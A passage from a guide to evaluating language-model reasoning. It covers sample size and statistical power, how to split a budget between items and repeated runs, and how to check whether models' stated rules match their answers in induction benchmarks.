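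Suppose I is 400, W is 4, C is 196 and E is 1,000, in squared percentage points, and the tester can afford 240 answers:

| Items | Wordings | Runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 10 | 5.7 |
| 240 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 120 | 2 | 1 | 3.2 |

Ten runs of 24 items are clearly the worst use of the budget here. Messing found the same pattern in real MMLU data, where differences between questions caused about 80% of the error. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a design that added questions first and then wordings.

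Extra runs are useful for comparing models on the same items, but extra items are better for estimating how well one model does in general. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports that averaging over repeated runs can make a comparison of two models on the same questions much more sensitive. Hard questions tend to be hard for both models, so much of the variation between questions cancels out, and what remains is mostly variation between runs. On a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was about 11 points when the comparison ignored which problem each answer belonged to. Matching the answers by problem reduced it to 8 points, and averaging over runs as well reduced it to between 2 and 4.

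### How many items a test needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect. With 24 pairs, a two-sided sign test at the 5% level needs at least 18 pairs in the predicted direction for a significant result. A model that favours the predicted argument 70% of the time will reach 18 only about 39% of the time, so the tester will usually miss this sizeable preference.

The smallest number of pairs that gives 80% power for that model is 49, of which 32 must go in the predicted direction.

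| True rate of predicted choices | Power with 24 pairs | Power with 49 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 27% |
| 70% | 39% | 81% |
| 80% | 81% | over 99% |

Power rises unevenly as pairs are added, because the number needed for a significant result goes up in whole steps. With 50 pairs, the tester needs 33 of them, and power falls back to 78%. Ties also use up pairs, so 60 would be a safer number to write. Detecting a true rate of 60% would take about 200 pairs.

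Han and colleagues used 24 pairs in each of three domains. With that many pairs, a reasoner with a true rate of 70% in every domain would get a significant result in all three only 6% of the time, and in none of them 23% of the time. A zero in their table is therefore weak evidence that an effect is absent. Analysing all 72 pairs together would have given a power of about 93%, but would have hidden any differences between mammals, birds and vehicles.

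Testing many phenomena creates the opposite risk. With the 33 comparisons for each group in their design, a reasoner who guessed every time would still have about a 53% chance of at least one significant result. *evalci* offers corrections that require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

Comparing the drops requires more data because it combines four uncertain percentages. The tester would need about 175 independent answers for each percentage to detect a remaining drop of 16 points with 80% power.

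### Did the right answer come from the right rule?

A correct answer can come from a wrong rule. In an example from *A2RBench* (2026), the list 5, 6 should become 10, 12. The intended rule is to double each number, but a complicated formula fitted to the examples can give the same answer.

In *MIRAGE*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) scored rules and answers separately. They generated rules for changing lists of numbers, such as replacing A, B, C with B+C, B+C, C, and showed models five examples of each. In one task the model had to state the rule, and in another it had to apply the change to a new list. On lists of three numbers, GPT-4o stated the right rule 41% of the time and gave the right answer 68% of the time. For Claude 3.5 the figures were 44% and 79%.

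The models seem to have relied partly on examples that resembled the new case. If 3, 3, 7 becomes 10, 10, 7, it is fairly easy to guess that 3, 4, 7 becomes 11, 11, 7 without knowing the full rule. To test this, Li and colleagues used lists of five numbers and varied how close the examples were to the test case. GPT-4o answered 84% correctly when every number in the examples was within one of the corresponding number in the test case, and 49% when every number was further away. A tester who wants to know whether a model has found a general rule should therefore choose test cases unlike the examples.

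The scoring causes some of the gap between rules and answers. A rule that is wrong in one respect gets no credit, but it may still give the right answer for a particular list. Five examples may also fit more than one rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) removed this second problem by checking that its examples fitted only one rule. Models saw 100 or 200 labelled cases, each with seven or eight attributes, of which at most four mattered.

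Four models from 2024 and early 2025 classified 67% to 83% of new cases correctly. Liu and colleagues then applied each model's stated rule to new cases, and the rules were right only 50% to 63% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The stated rules usually included almost every attribute, relevant or not. So the models could use a pattern they could not describe. A small model trained to state rules recovered the right rule 96% of the time, but the accuracy of its direct answers fell from 64% to 50%. Training on both skills raised both to at least 97%.

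It helps to make a third comparison, between the answer and the model's own stated rule:

| Stated rule | Answer | Answer follows the stated rule? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Yes | The model found the rule or remembered it |
| Right | Wrong | No | It had trouble applying the rule |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | The wrong rule happens to work for this case |
| Wrong | Right | No | It used a similar example, or a pattern it cannot describe |
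| Wrong | Wrong | Yes | It inferred the wrong rule and applied it correctly |

*MatheMagic* (2025), a test of arithmetic with altered rules, compared models' wrong answers with the rules they had stated. The models had usually followed their stated rule correctly, but the rule was wrong. Most of the errors were therefore in induction, which could not have been determined from the score alone.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) also checked for simple copying in *HERO'S JOURNEY*. In their text game, a player reads accounts of earlier adventures and works out, for example, which weapon will defeat a new guardian. Some models did fairly well but scored almost nothing for stating the rule. The researchers calculated how often a player would succeed by choosing at random among the options in the accounts. On one of the eight tasks, the models' performance followed this random-choice rate as the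 number of accounts changed, instead of rising as the accounts revealed more of the rule, so they were probably copying. The same calculation is a useful baseline for any test in which the right answer can appear among the examples.

### Limits of a model's explanation

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should judge a model's final answer and also whether its intermediate steps are valid and faithful. Steps are faithful if they reflect how the model really reached its answer, which is much harder to check than validity.

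Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models and people for both a rule and an answer on 480 simple grid puzzles similar to ARC-AGI. With the grids as text, OpenAI's o3 solved about 76% and people solved 73%. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with a wrong rule or one that the designers had not intended, compared with about 7% of people's. Some models gave rules based on the numbers that stood for colours, such as sorting shapes by colour code. When the grids were images, however, o3 stated the intended rule more often (40% of puzzles) than it produced the right grid (29%).

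The human figure is uncertain because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers. If all of those had been unintended or wrong, the human share of such rules would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's. An unintended rule is not necessarily bad, since it may fit every example the solver saw.

In over 90% of the cases examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule. That makes the rules informative, but a model could write a plausible rule to suit an answer it had reached some other way. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category all three times for only about 55% of the puzzles.

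Asking the model for a rule can also change its answers. When Li and colleagues told GPT-4o to state a rule and then apply it, its accuracy on new lists fell from 76% to 56%. The tester can avoid this by asking for the rule afterwards or in a separate conversation, but then the model may describe a rule it did not use.

Zheng and colleagues used a language model to score explanations and compared its scores with those of two people on a set of 99. The model agreed with each person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. That is reassuring for their test, but Messing found that the choice of judge was the largest source of error in a set of safety ratings. It is safer to use several judges who don't know which model or person wrote each explanation.

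For property induction, even a faithful explanation may not separate reasoning from recall, because the sound reason is often the one in the textbook. The tester can instead use the explanation to predict the model's other answers. If a model says that R7 is the better choice because dorvels and traskets are very different, the tester can ask again in the version where traskets eat dorvels. A model that repeats its explanation with the same confidence has not considered that traskets could have got the enzyme by eating dorvels.
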